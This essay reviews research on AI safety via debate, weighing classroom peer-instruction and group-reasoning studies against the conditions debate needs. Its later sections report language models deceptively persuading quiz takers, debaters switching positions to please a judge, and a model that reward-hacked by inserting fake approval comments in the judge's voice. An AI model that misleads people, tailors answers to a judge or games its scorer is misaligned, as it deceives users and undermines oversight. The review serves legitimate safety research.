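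People in these experiments could still have been influenced merely by somebody disagreeing. Claidière, Trouche and Mercier separated the effect of seeing another answer from that of hearing the reasons for it in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs* (2017). They seated 226 first-year students in 12 large groups and gave them the Linda problem and another puzzle with a tempting wrong answer. Students in half the groups discussed their answers with the people around them, while those in the other half could look at their neighbours' answers but not talk. Few students had the right answer at first. It spread through the groups that talked, but spread little or not at all in the silent groups.

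On problems like these, there is a large truth advantage. Trouche and colleagues chose them as a limiting case in which arguments would be most likely to matter. Their results show that people can recognise a good argument when most of them start with the wrong answer, but not how often such an argument exists for real questions.

### Where the truth advantage fails

The failures are more useful for predicting what will happen in a debate. In some, people have the right answer but can't make the case for it. Trouche and colleagues describe an experiment by Zarnoth and Sniezek (1997) in which pairs solved easy mathematical problems. In 12 pairs the more confident partner was wrong, and seven of those pairs adopted the wrong answer. Some of the partners with right answers may have guessed. In another study, people who alone had the right answer and weren't very sure of it tended to keep quiet.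 Able debaters should have neither problem, because they have to speak and presumably know their case.

A debater may need to explain what is wrong with the other answer as well as defend the right one. Trouche and colleagues gave groups of French ten-year-olds a puzzle about a stamp collector who buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it for €90. The collector makes €20, but €10 can seem right because paying €80 for a stamp that had just sold for €70 looks like a loss that cancels the first profit. On two other arithmetic problems, groups that contained a child with the right answer adopted it in 14 cases out of 15. On the stamp problem they did so in only 8 out of 13, and the children's confidence predicted which answer the group adopted about as well as correctness did. The children who were right had added up the transactions correctly, but Trouche and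 colleagues suspect they couldn't explain what was wrong with the other answer, which seemed just as reasonable.

Levin and Druyan (1993) gave schoolchildren a physics problem that depended on the difference between ordinary speed and speed of rotation, a distinction 13-year-olds had presumably never learned. Discussion made their answers worse. Trouche and colleagues argue that the children may still have been persuaded by arguments, since the case for the wrong answer was sensible given the physics they knew.

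Similarly, Stanovich and West (1999) gave people written arguments for and against the standard answers to a range of reasoning problems. On most problems, more people moved towards the standard answer than away from it. On base-rate problems, which ask people to combine new evidence with how common something is, the arguments for the standard answer were no more convincing than those against it. Experts had also long argued over those problems.

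### Laughlin's conditions and the questions meant for debate

Patrick Laughlin, a psychologist who studied group problem solving, had already worked out when to expect each kind of result. Laughlin and Ellis (1986) call an answer demonstrable when four conditions hold. The group agrees on a system of concepts, such as arithmetic or logic, within which the problem has an answer. There is enough information to find the answer. Members who can't solve the problem know enough about the system to recognise a correct solution when they are shown one. The member who has solved it has the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate the solution to the others.

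The Linda problem meets all four conditions, and one member with the right answer is usually enough for the group to solve it. On the geography questions, the students share a notion of west and east but not the information needed to settle the answer. In the problem about speeds, the listeners didn't know enough to recognise the solution. A good ConcepTest comes fairly close to meeting the conditions, because the students have just studied the relevant ideas and can check an argument like the one about the circle on the heated plate. But this holds only for students who have understood the reading, which may be why the right answer had a clear advantage in the psychology classes but still lost so many disagreements.

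On many of the questions meant for debate, the judge wouldn't recognise a correct solution, so the third condition fails for the question as a whole. The scheme of Irving and colleagues is best understood as an attempt to meet that condition on smaller points within the question. A judge who knows nothing about Bali can still understand that a passport will not arrive in time. If every dispute can be narrowed to a point like that, and the judge can see how it bears on the original question, correct answers could have the same advantage in debate that they were found to have in group reasoning. A disputed step in a proof or a program that fails on a particular input might qualify. A forecast, or a judgement based on years of experience with similar cases, is more like the geography questions, because the expert has the knowledge but no short way to derive the answer from what the judge already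 accepts.

Debate may not meet the fourth condition. Able debaters are motivated, but a limit on the length of their statements may leave them too little time. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation* also concludes that discussion helps when people disagree but have common incentives, whereas a debater who is wrong is as motivated to convince the judge as one who is right.

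Even if all this is right, the safe questions are hard to pick out in advance. Koriat's later work suggests that people can't tell which questions are misleading, even after being warned that some are. Expertise may not help much. Maries and Singh asked 30 physics instructors to name the most popular wrong answer to each question on the force test. The instructors did better than chance but missed many of the common mistakes, and those with more teaching experience did no better than the rest. People who set up a debate may therefore have trouble knowing whether their judge initially leans towards the wrong answer.

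## Taking part in an argument and only listening to one

Between the two votes, students who think that the hole in a heated plate shrinks work out why they think so, explain their reason to a neighbour, answer the neighbour's questions, and find out what is wrong with their reasoning. Debate judges usually just read a transcript and pick a side. They may explain things to themselves along the way, but they don't have to explain them to anyone else. Nobody questions them or corrects their mistakes, because the speakers don't know what the judges are thinking. Premise 3 holds only if argument still helps people who don't explain their reasoning to others and aren't questioned or corrected.

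Students in peer instruction also commit to an answer before they talk. A judge could do that too, but committing first may not matter much. In a second experiment in *Effective variations of peer instruction*, 108 students took a lecture course or one of three versions of peer instruction, which differed in whether students had to commit to an answer first or reach a consensus afterwards. Students learned the concepts better in all three versions than in lectures, and the researchers found no difference in concept learning between the versions.

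The psychologist Michelene Chi sorts learning activities into four modes by what the learner visibly does (Chi, Kang and Yaghmourian, 2017, *Why Students Learn More From Dialogue- Than Monologue-Videos*). Passive learners only pay attention. Active learners also handle the material, for example by underlining it, but add nothing to it. Constructive learners produce something new, such as an explanation. Interactive learners do this together, building on each other's contributions. Chi expects each mode to teach more than the one before. Students in peer instruction are interactive and a judge reading a transcript is passive, so on this view the judge should learn much less.

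### Explaining in silence, aloud and on paper

*Peer instruction improves comprehension and transfer of physiological concepts* (Versteeg, van Blankenstein and colleagues, 2018) compared discussion with self-explanation at Leiden University. In the study, 317 first-year medical students answered questions on two physiological concepts, resistance and compliance. Some students then discussed their answers on one concept with a randomly chosen partner. Others went over theirs in silence, using a summary sheet to help them come up with explanations. Everyone then answered the same questions again alone.

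Correct answers rose from 39% to 52% with discussion and from 35% to 43% with silent self-explanation, so students who didn't talk improved more than half as much as those who did.

The value of talking depended on whether the partner had the right answer. Of the answers that were wrong at first, 63% became right if the partner had the right answer, 19% if the partner was also wrong, and 22% if the student explained the answer silently instead. Students with a wrong partner also had to explain themselves and respond to somebody, but they did no better than students who worked in silence, so the benefit came from hearing somebody with the right answer. That is encouraging for debate, where assigning sides can guarantee that somebody argues for the right answer.

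Versteeg and colleagues also report that students who began with the right answer kept it more often when their partner was wrong (95%) than when their partner was right (86%), and they suggest that disagreement deepened these students' understanding. But their figures for pairs contradict these percentages. In 20% of the pairs with one right member, both members ended up wrong, so at most 80% of the right students in those pairs kept their answers. When both members began right, only 6% of pairs lost one of the right answers, so about 97% of those students kept theirs. The 95% and 86% may have been swapped, though switching them back would not make the figures match exactly. If the pair figures are correct, students who defended a right answer to a wrong partner kept it no more often than students who explained their answers silently, who kept 81% of their right answers.

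The students then answered new questions on both concepts. They did better on the concept they had worked on, but whether they had talked or explained in silence made no significant difference. Average scores were 0.95 and 0.89, respectively, on questions in a familiar context, and 0.80 and 0.82 on questions in a new one. This is close to the missing experiment, which would ask an isomorphic question after silent reflection. It suggests that part of the talkers' lead on the repeated questions came from picking up answers. With so few questions, though, the study could easily have missed a modest difference in understanding.

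Talking had a larger advantage over silent reflection in the physics experiment that also included a distracting task. The choice of questions may be part of the reason. *When Talking Is Better Than Staying Quiet* (Lasry, Charles and colleagues, 2009), an earlier account of what appears to be the same experiment, reports that six of the nine questions were about the acceleration of a single ball thrown upwards, at three points in its flight. A neighbour who knew that gravity accelerates the ball equally at all three points could correct up to six answers at once.

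Henderson (2020), in *Adapting a Popular Technique in College Lecture Halls to K–12 Classrooms*, compared talking with listening. One teacher taught four physics classes, each in a different way, and repeated this the next year, with 250 students in all. Between the votes, one class talked in pairs, one wrote in journals, one did both, and one listened to the teacher explain the topic further. On a standard test of the concept of force, students on average gained 33.7% of the points they could have gained. Those who talked gained the most, 6.6% more than those who listened. According to *Beyond "active learning"* (2023), a summary of Henderson's research, only the talking classes did significantly better than the listening classes, so writing out reasons, which Chi would call constructive, wasn't enough. But there were only two classes of each kind, so the results may partly reflect which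 students were in them. The listeners also heard a teacher they could trust, whereas the judge of a debate hears two people who disagree.

### Watching somebody else's dialogue

A judge is more like a student who watches other people discuss a mistake. In *Saying the wrong thing*, Muller, Bewes and colleagues (2008) had 364 physics students at the University of Sydney each watch one of four online videos on Newton's first and second laws. The students could not ask questions or reply. The first video was a seven-minute explanation of the correct physics, and the second added interesting extra material. In the third, the speaker also described common misconceptions and explained what was wrong with them. In the fourth, a tutor discussed the same misconceptions with a student who held them. For example, the student thinks that a juggler's hand gives a ball an upward force that fades as the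 ball rises. The tutor asks whether the hand can still push the ball after letting go.

On a 26-question test, the average score rose by 1.8 points after the plain explanation, 2.4 after the longer one, 4.4 after the refutation and 4.8 after the dialogue. The gains from the refutation and the dialogue were about the same, and both were significantly larger than the other two. So students can learn from a disagreement without taking part in it, and one speaker who states and refutes the wrong idea may teach them as well as two people discussing it.

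This is good evidence for premise 3, because a judge in a debate also hears the wrong answer and the objections to it. But in the videos the wrong idea is always refuted, and physics educators had checked the script. The student in the dialogue is honestly confused, while a debater with a wrong answer keeps defending it. Muller and colleagues mention earlier research in which some readers found support for their misconceptions in texts meant to refute them, because the refutation wasn't direct enough. A debate could easily have the same effect on a judge.

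Chi and Roy (2006), in *Learning from Observing Tutoring Collaboratively*, compared watching a tutoring session with taking part in one. An experienced instructor tutored ten students, one at a time, on three mechanics problems. Ten pairs of other students each watched a recording of one session while solving the same problems together. Students in three other groups worked in pairs with a textbook, watched a recording alone, or studied alone. The table gives each group's scores on a test of deeper knowledge, adjusted for prior knowledge.

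| What students did | Score |
|---|---|
| Had a tutor | 62.1% |
| Watched the tutoring in pairs | 59.5% |
| Worked in pairs without the recording | 50.9% |
| Watched the tutoring alone | 43.5% |
| Studied alone | 41.1% |

The pairs who watched did about as well as the students with a tutor, and both did significantly better than the other three groups. Students who watched alone did hardly better than those who studied alone. Among those who watched alone, the more active students, who for example controlled the tape or wrote on the board, scored 54.2%, while the passive ones scored 37.7%. They were not told how active to be, so the active ones may simply have been keener or better students.

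Chi's group later repeated the comparison with diffusion, a concept that students often misunderstand. Forty students watched videos in pairs, showing either a tutor working with a student or the same tutor lecturing. On the 11 questions that required students to apply the idea in an unfamiliar setting, those who watched the dialogue improved about as much as the students in the videos, while those who watched the lecture did not improve significantly. But all the watchers had to discuss the problems with their partners and fill in a workbook, so they took part in a conversation as well as listening to the tutor. A panel of judges who talk to each other would be in a similar position, but a judge who reads alone is more like the students who watched alone.

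Chi and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment that separated being questioned from being corrected. They told tutors not to give hints or feedback, and to use only general prompts such as "What were you thinking there?" The students learned as much as those with ordinary tutoring. This is hard to reconcile with the Leiden result, where talking to a wrong partner was no better than silence. Perhaps a tutor's prompts make a student think harder than talking to a confused classmate does. If so, judges may miss a benefit when nobody asks them to explain their thinking.

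### Discussing mistakes with an AI peer

Weijers, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *From Intuition to Understanding*, tested whether physics students could learn by discussing their own mistakes with a language model. They recruited 165 students from an introductory university course and analysed data from 141. After a 30-question test, a website showed students each question they had got wrong and asked them to explain their reasoning. Half the students then discussed the mistake with GPT-4o for three rounds, while the other half talked to it about the history of physics. All of them then took a second test with different questions on the same concepts.

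Both groups scored about 51% on the first test. On the second test, the students who had discussed their mistakes scored 73.2% and the others 62.7%. Both groups had written out their reasoning and learned which answers were wrong, so neither of these explains the 10.5-point difference. Memorised answers don't explain it either, because the second test used new questions.

The researchers had told students to treat the model as a peer that could get up to 40% of the questions wrong. Physics graduate students later graded all 822 conversations. The model explained the key idea clearly in about 55% of them and wrongly in 11%, but the quality of the explanation made no significant difference to whether students answered the matching question correctly on the second test. Weijers and colleagues suggest that students learned more from thinking the problem through and discussing it than from the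 explanation.

That may be right, but the experiment can't show it because it had no group that only read the model's explanations. Many students in the discussion group did little more than read. The graders judged 16% of the conversations clearly disengaged, and in another 43% the student's replies were short and their engagement was moderate or hard to judge. Some students said they had understood their mistake after the model's first message. A better test of premise 3 would add a group of students who read somebody else's conversation about the same mistake and could not reply.

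The model was also less like a fallible classmate than the warning suggests. It was given the correct answer, along with the student's answer and reasoning, and instructed to persuade the student to change their mind. It had GPT-4o's usual weaknesses in explaining physics, but it always argued for the correct answer. The study therefore doesn't show what would happen if a second model defended the student's mistake.

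### A right verdict without understanding

Peer instruction is meant to give students a lasting understanding that they can apply to other problems. A debate succeeds if the judge picks the right answer to one question, even if the judge has forgotten the reasons by the next day. Evidence that passive listeners learn little therefore counts less against debate than it would against a teaching method.

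Suppose two debaters argue about the heated plate. One quotes a textbook that says the hole grows, and software confirms that the quotation is genuine. The other has no good reply, so the judge correctly decides that the hole grows. The judge is then asked an isomorphic question, whether the gap in a C-shaped metal ring widens or narrows when the ring is heated. It widens, because every dimension of the ring grows in proportion, including the width of the gap. A judge who had followed the argument about the circle could work this out, but one who had relied on the quotation would have to guess. Only the second question can distinguish these two judges, just as isomorphic questions separated understanding from copying in the genetics classes. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) put related questions to human judges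 after a debate.

A judge could fail the second question and still have given a reliable first verdict. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had people judge debates about short stories they had not read. The debaters could quote the story, and software marked the genuine quotations. A judge could correctly decide why a character left home without knowing how the story ends. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that even AI judges that seldom solve a problem alone can check an answer well when the debate gives them something they can verify. In the same study, for three sets of models, 94% to 99% of verdicts stayed the same after the judge saw the rebuttals as well as the opening statements. So in those debates, the judge benefited mostly from seeing the two cases side by side and little from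 the rebuttals.

It still matters how the judge reached the verdict. A judge might choose the side with more quotations, which would work until the side with the wrong answer learned to quote more. Understanding the argument gives some protection against this, and a reader can gain that understanding without taking part. Trouche and colleagues gave people a written argument about the Linda problem, and nearly all of those it persuaded could then justify the right answer. But that argument was only a few sentences long and relied only on things the readers already knew.

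### Letting the judge ask questions

Letting judges ask questions would make them more like participants, and there is some reason to expect this to help. *It Couldn't Help But Overhear* (2024), a paper on dialogue systems, cites a 1989 study by Schober and Clark as evidence that people in a conversation build an understanding together, while those who overhear it only receive the result. A debate judge is somewhere in between, since the speakers address the judge but can't tell what the judge has misunderstood.

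Khan and colleagues tested this with human judges. In some debates, the judge only read the finished transcript. In others, the judge could comment after each of the three rounds, ask either debater a question, or point to an issue that needed settling. Judges were equally accurate in both settings. The researchers found this surprising, because questions should let judges steer a debate towards whatever they are most unsure about.

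The judges' mistakes suggest a reason. When judges chose the wrong side in a debate, the most common cause was a weak argument for the right answer, usually one with poorly chosen quotations. A judge who hasn't read the story can ask for better evidence, but doesn't know which passage to ask about. In consultancy, judges most often went wrong because they failed to get the key quotations from a consultant defending the wrong answer. A student asking a neighbour about the heated plate has an easier job, because the student has already tried to work out the problem.

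In the debates described by Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, the judge has more control, and can comment, ask questions and decide when the debate ends. The instructions describe good debaters as those who respond to the judge's questions and don't just repeat their case. This is closer to a classroom conversation, but measuring what the questions contribute would require comparing these debates with similar ones in which the judge stays silent.

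Questions don't seem to make up for the lack of an opponent either. In the consultancies of Carro and colleagues, the judge questions the single speaker, but human judges were 51% accurate beforehand and 49% accurate afterward. Questions may help more when a judge has misunderstood an argument than when a judge lacks a fact. The short-story debates mostly tested judges who lacked facts, because their main disadvantage was that they had not read the story.

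## Speakers who want to convince and speakers rewarded for misleading

According to premise 4, argument still helps the listener when one of the speakers has a reason to hide the truth. Unlike an honest classmate, a speaker may be trying to win the argument, even if they believe everything they say, or may gain something when the listener believes a falsehood. Students in peer instruction argue for what they believe, and they try to win only in the mild sense that the teacher has asked them to convince each other. Debaters may also believe their answers, but they always argue to win, and a debater with a false answer is rewarded only if the judge makes a mistake. Classroom experiments provide some evidence about arguing to win, but evidence about rewards for misleading has to come from elsewhere.

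### The payoffs of classmates and debaters

Suppose Ana thinks the hole in the heated plate grows, Ben thinks it shrinks, and their teacher gives a point for a correct second vote. Two debaters defend the same two answers before a judge, and the debater the judge picks gets a point. The table shows what each of the four earns, depending on which answer wins.

| Answer that prevails | Ana | Ben | Debater for "grows" | Debater for "shrinks" |
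|---|---|---|---|---|
| It grows (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| It shrinks (wrong) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Ben gains a point if Ana convinces him, whereas the debater in his position gains one by winning the argument. If neither student convinces the other, Ana gets 1 and Ben gets 0. In courses like Mazur's, students earn credit just for taking part, so Ana and Ben would earn the same whatever they answered, and Ben would still have no reason to resist Ana's argument.

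The debater for "grows" also has a different incentive from Ana, who gets her point even if she says nothing to Ben. The debater gets a point only by convincing the judge, so it has more reason to explain its answer well and to find out what is wrong with the other answer. This reward makes a debater with the right answer more diligent than Ana, but it also makes a debater with the wrong answer less trustworthy than Ben. Whether the judge ends up better off depends on which effect is larger.

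### When wrong answers cost marks

Even a reward for being right changes how students talk. James (2006), in *The effect of grading incentive on student discourse in Peer Instruction*, compared two large college astronomy classes. The first gave little credit for wrong answers, and the second gave them full credit. In the first class, the partner who knew more tended to dominate the conversation. Partners in the second class examined both people's ideas more evenly and were far more likely to vote for different answers afterwards. James concludes that the second class's votes gave the teacher a more accurate picture of what students understood.

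James, Barbieri and Garcia (2008, *What Are They Talking About?*) recorded conversations in two introductory astronomy courses over two semesters and again found that one partner tended to take over when wrong answers earned little credit. According to a University of British Columbia summary, James and Willoughby (2011) found that students discussed their opinions about the question and then voted accordingly, as teachers might expect, in only about 40% of conversations. They also found that giving marks for correct answers harmed the conversation.

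James's first comparison involved only two classes, so something other than the grading may explain part of the difference. But the result makes sense given the students' incentives. If Ben wants the point and suspects that Ana knows more, his best move is to find out her answer and click it. The class would then score higher on the second vote, which would raise the revote gain even though Ben had done less thinking. Revote gains from graded classes may therefore reflect more deference than gains from ungraded ones.

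A student with marks at stake has a reason to stop arguing and defer, whereas a debater who defers loses. So the grading studies don't predict that debaters will become passive, though they do show that fairly small rewards can change a discussion. Studies in which pupils had to defend a position are closer to debate.

### Persuading a partner or agreeing with one

Felton, Garcia-Mila and Gilabert (2009), in *Deliberation versus Dispute*, studied 101 twelve-year-olds at a school near Tarragona, Spain. Over eight science lessons, the pupils read about three energy policy dilemmas, such as which kind of power station the city should build, and took a position on each. The researchers then paired pupils who disagreed. They told some pairs to reach a consensus and propose a solution together. They told members of other pairs to convince their partner, rebut the weak points in the partner's choice,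 and keep their own position until the end. A third group worked alone for the same time, listing advantages and disadvantages.

Afterwards, all the pupils took a test on energy sources and wrote an essay recommending an energy plan for their region. The researchers scored both out of 10.

| Group | Knowledge test | Argument quality |
|---|---|---|
| Sought consensus | 6.7 | 4.5 |
| Tried to persuade | 5.3 | 2.9 |
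| Worked alone | 3.7 | 1.9 |

The pupils who had sought consensus wrote significantly better arguments than those who had tried to persuade. They also scored higher on the knowledge test, but not significantly so. Compared with pupils who worked alone, those who had sought consensus did significantly better on both measures, while those who had tried to persuade did not do significantly better on either.

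Felton and colleagues suggest an explanation. A person who hears a good counterargument can dismiss it, concede it but change the subject, adjust their position, or give the position up. Pupils who must convince their partner can use only the first two. The transcripts fit this explanation, since pupils trying to persuade made about twice as many bare assertions, such as "I'm right and that's all". In one conversation, a boy who favoured nuclear power kept bringing up acid rain, his partner kept bringing up radioactive leaks, and both ended by saying they would not change their minds.

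A debater with an assigned side has the same two options. The result is therefore a bad sign for debate, but perhaps not a very bad one, because the essays measured what the speakers learned, not what a listener would have learned from them. For example, pupils got a point for discussing the limitations of their own proposal, which 22 of 34 did in the consensus group and 12 of 31 did in the persuasion group. But a judge doesn't need a debater to admit the weaknesses of its case as long as the opponent points them out. The two groups were closer at naming the faults of the energy sources they rejected, and the persuasion group was not significantly worse.

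In a later paper, *The Effect of Argumentative Task Goal on the Quality of Argumentative Discourse*, Garcia-Mila, Gilabert and colleagues (2013) analysed the conversations themselves, classifying the arguments by their parts, such as claims, supporting data and rebuttals. Six of the types they found included a rebuttal, and the consensus group scored significantly higher on five of them. This is more worrying for debate, since judges depend on rebuttals. However, the topic and the group sizes (31 and 34) match those of the earlier study, so these are probably the same pupils and the result is not independent confirmation.

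Other researchers have found advantages in arguing to persuade. In *Persuasion versus deliberation* (2026), 168 Chinese fourth-graders discussed controversial topics from a course on morality and law, in pairs that aimed either to persuade or to reach consensus. The persuasion pairs mostly competed, but they became better than the consensus pairs at answering an argument directly and using evidence, and they kept these skills when they later wrote alone. The study suggests that persuasion may be a good starting point for children because they already know how to do it.

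Experience in arguing also seems to matter. Felton and Crowell (2022), in *Argumentation as a Collaborative Enterprise*, had 157 pairs who disagreed about capital punishment discuss it by online chat. Some participants were first-year college students, and others were law students or doctoral students in science. When the first-year students tried to persuade each other, they made more new claims than when they sought consensus, often without answering what their partner had just said. The graduate students made new claims about equally often under either goal. They were also more likely than the first-year students to ask for an explanation, restate the other person's argument, or get the other person to commit to a view. In one conversation, a graduate student trying to persuade her partner revised her argument twice after the partner made a good point.

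Seeking agreement can make people less critical. Felton and Crowell cite an experiment by Asterhan, Butler and Schwarz (2010), in which undergraduates who aimed to persuade were more competitive but also reasoned more critically. They also cite Thiebach, Mayweg-Paus and Jucks (2016), who found that people looking for common ground could accept ideas without checking them.

Competition seems to hurt inexperienced arguers who talk past each other, but these results don't support a general rule that it makes arguments worse. Capable AI debaters may be more like the law students than the twelve-year-olds, and a judge can at least demand that they answer each other. But Felton and Crowell did not measure whether anyone learned anything, so their results show only that experienced people can argue to win and still engage with what the other person says.

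None of these researchers assigned anybody a false answer to defend. Felton and colleagues thought it essential that the pupils really disagreed, so they re-paired them for each dilemma. Questions about energy policy and capital punishment also have no known correct answer, so the researchers could not measure whether the listener moved towards the truth.

### What an opponent adds

Classmates who share a wrong answer usually don't challenge it, whereas a debater is rewarded for exposing its opponent's error. This reward is the main reason to hope that debate will work even though some speakers have an incentive to mislead.

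The economics paper *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) models a decision maker who depends on better-informed people with a stake in the decision. These people can leave facts out but cannot state false ones. A careful decision maker may then need only one informant. Suppose a seller doesn't mention a used car's mileage. A buyer who understands the seller's motives will assume the mileage is as high as it could be, so the seller does better to reveal it unless it really is that high.

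A naive buyer, who doesn't draw this conclusion, can be misled by the omission. But two informants with sufficiently opposed interests can protect even a naive decision maker, because whenever one leaves out facts in a way that leads to the wrong decision, the other gains by supplying them. A debate judge who knows little about the subject is in much the same position as the naive buyer, so the result is encouraging.

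But it depends on the speakers being unable to lie. The digit experiment by Irving and colleagues meets this condition. Debates about short stories partly meet it, since a debater can't pass off a fake quotation as genuine but can misrepresent what a real one implies. In most verbal arguments, a debater can invent a fact, and the opponent must then convince the judge that it is invented.

So the case for debate also needs Irving and colleagues' claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A simple model shows how much harder it must be. Let w be the probability that the judge picks the true answer when one debater defends it and an equally able debater defends a false one. Suppose the debaters choose their own answers, and each wins half the time if both tell the truth or both lie.

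Against an honest opponent, a debater wins with probability 1/2 by telling the truth and 1 − w by lying. Against a lying opponent, those probabilities are w and 1/2. In both cases, telling the truth is better exactly when w is greater than 1/2. If w is 0.6, for example, honesty raises a debater's chance of winning by 10 percentage points, whether or not the opponent lies.

Even if w is high on average, a debater may do better to lie on some questions. Suppose the truth wins 90% of the time on four-fifths of questions and 30% of the time on the rest. The judge would be right 78% of the time overall, but a debater that could recognise the second group of questions would win more often by lying on them. These might be questions like whether Lima is west of Miami, where the judge starts out with a misleading picture. Debaters who can choose their answers can therefore be honest on every question,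 but honesty is the better strategy only where w exceeds 1/2.

### Whether lying is harder than refuting a lie

Debate may favor the honest speaker because a false answer must be consistent with everything the judge can check, while an opponent needs to find only one inconsistency. But a debater can invent a fact in a sentence that the opponent may need a paragraph to correct, and some arguments are too complex to refute. Judges also have biases that a debater can exploit. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) found that in debates the researchers had manipulated, the most confident human judges were right less than half the time.

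It is easier to measure how well people resist a lie when nobody refutes it. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,242 people online for *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. Some took a quiz of ten two-choice questions, including trivia, illusions and forecasts, and could earn money for right answers. Most quiz takers chatted about each question with a persuader, either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Human persuaders could earn money when the quiz taker chose the assigned answer. Quiz takers knew only that their partner might be a person or an AI, and might or might not be helpful.

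People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the answers right.

| Persuader | Arguing for the right answer | Arguing for the wrong answer | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 78.0% | 62.4% | 70.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% | 68.8% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. On average, a human persuader with a randomly assigned side left the quiz takers exactly as accurate as they would have been alone, and Claude left them slightly less accurate. Claude was more persuasive than the humans both when it argued for the right answer and when it argued for a wrong one. A follow-up with another language model, DeepSeek v3, had a similar result. Accuracy was 75.3% alone, 83.6% with truthful persuasion and 57.8% with deceptive persuasion, and the two persuasion conditions average 70.7%. So without an opponent, a more persuasive speaker doesn't help listeners who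 can't tell which side the speaker was assigned.

Truthful arguments still had an advantage. When people answered alone, about 30% of their answers were wrong and 70% were right, so persuaders had fewer errors to correct than right answers to spoil. Claude's truthful arguments raised accuracy by 12.2 points, or 41% of the errors. Its deceptive arguments lowered accuracy by 15.1 points, or 22% of the right answers. For human persuaders, the figures were 26% and 11%. By this measure, people were roughly twice as hard to talk out of a right answer as out of a wrong one. Mazur said much the same about students, but here the persuaders arguing for wrong answers were trying to mislead.

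These shares are net changes, so they may hide some switching in the other direction, and people may have resisted the advice partly because they knew it might be bad. Still, the results suggest that a listener can have some protection against lies even before an opponent speaks. The experiment can't show how much more protection an opponent would add.

Liu and colleagues also found that people learned to distrust Claude. Its success in arguing for wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each further question, while its success in arguing for right ones did not fall significantly. Quiz takers went from following its advice 73% of the time to about 60% after Claude had argued against a right answer and they had stayed at least 80% sure of it. Human persuaders had no such decline. A judge could likewise learn which arguments to distrust over many debates, but not from a single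 one.

Claude's style may have contributed to its success. Its contributions to each chat averaged 70 words, against 14 for the human persuaders. It also used more words such as "completely" and "totally", which, in the researchers' statistical analysis, partly accounted for its advantage. If a persuader sounds certain of every answer, a listener can't use confidence as a clue the way students can.

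#### Debaters arguing against their own opinions

Speakers may argue less well for something they don't believe, which would make lying harder even when they have a strong incentive to lie. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, point out that most debate experiments don't test this, because they treat defending a wrong answer as lying. A debater that sincerely believes the wrong answer may argue for it as well as an opponent argues for the right one.

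Four language models gave their opinions on 300 questions without agreed answers, many of them moral dilemmas, such as whether to break a promise or break the law. Each question was asked repeatedly and in different words, and only the 145 on which all four models were consistent were kept. The models then debated each other in front of a weaker model. In debates where both sides spoke at the same time in each round, every model argued for both positions, and all four were more persuasive when defending the position they agreed with.

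Carro and colleagues take this as support for the claim that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, but the judge's own opinions could also explain it. The judge chose the same position in about 85% of the debates on a given question, whichever debater defended it, which suggests that it often followed a prior opinion. Language models tend to have similar training, so the judge may often have agreed with the debaters' opinions. A debater would then win more often on the side it believed, even if it argued equally well for both.

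Another result counts against the researchers' interpretation. They had a different model compare arguments that the same debater had made for and against its own opinion, and that model rated the arguments against the debater's opinion as clearer and more relevant. So the debaters don't seem to have argued badly when they argued against their own opinions. They won less often in those debates, possibly because the judge also disagreed with the position they were defending.

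The models also didn't always choose to defend what they believed. When the researchers described a judge whose views conflicted with a model's opinion, the model often switched to the position the judge would like, but it rarely did so without that description. The payoffs would give the models a reason to switch if they expected the judge to be easier to persuade in one direction. The switching also casts doubt on the hope that debaters who can choose their answers will choose honestly, although the experiment had no correct answers, so nobody could tell whether switching took the models further from the truth.

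### Debaters trained to win

The debaters in these experiments had instructions to persuade but no training to win debates. Experiments with trained debaters should reveal more, because a model rewarded for winning will gradually learn whatever persuades the judge, which may be better arguments or better tricks.

In an early and hopeful result, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) found that judges became more accurate as debaters became better at winning. The debaters were language models trained on debates against copies of themselves about the content of long texts, and the judges were also language models. Debaters had to defend a wrong answer half the time, and in those debates the training rewarded them for misleading the judge. The researchers also trained lone speakers to persuade a judge without an opponent,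 and that did not make the judge more accurate. Together, these results are close to what premise 4 requires, because rewarding speakers for winning improved judgments only when an opponent could answer them.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied reward hacking in a larger model over a long period of training. Reward hacking happens when a model learns to get a high score by exploiting the scorer's mistakes. The risk is high when the scorer is a weaker model, because there are more mistakes to exploit.

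In their experiment, a model acting as "Alice" solved a competition mathematics problem. The same model, acting as "Bob", then wrote a short critique of the solution, and a weaker model judged whether Alice's final answer was correct. The judge voted eight times. Alice received the share r of votes that went to her and Bob received 1 − r, so six votes out of eight gave her 0.75 and him 0.25. These are the debaters' payoffs in the earlier table, except that the judge can split the point. Alice could choose any answer, but Bob always had to argue against it, so whenever Alice was right, he earned more by misleading the judge.

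For comparison, the researchers trained Alice without Bob. Her reward kept rising, but her accuracy peaked and then fell. She had learned to write comments in the voice of the judge or Bob, as if somebody had already approved the solution. By 60% of the way through training, nearly all her solutions contained these comments. The judge's evaluations became shorter and more superficial.

With Bob present, Alice did not develop this habit. Her accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob, and stayed near its peak as training continued. Training with the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without Bob and training with the correct answers (2.1 of 4.7 points). The gain in peak accuracy is small, but the stability matters more, because people would use this method when they have no answer key and so couldn't tell when to stop training.

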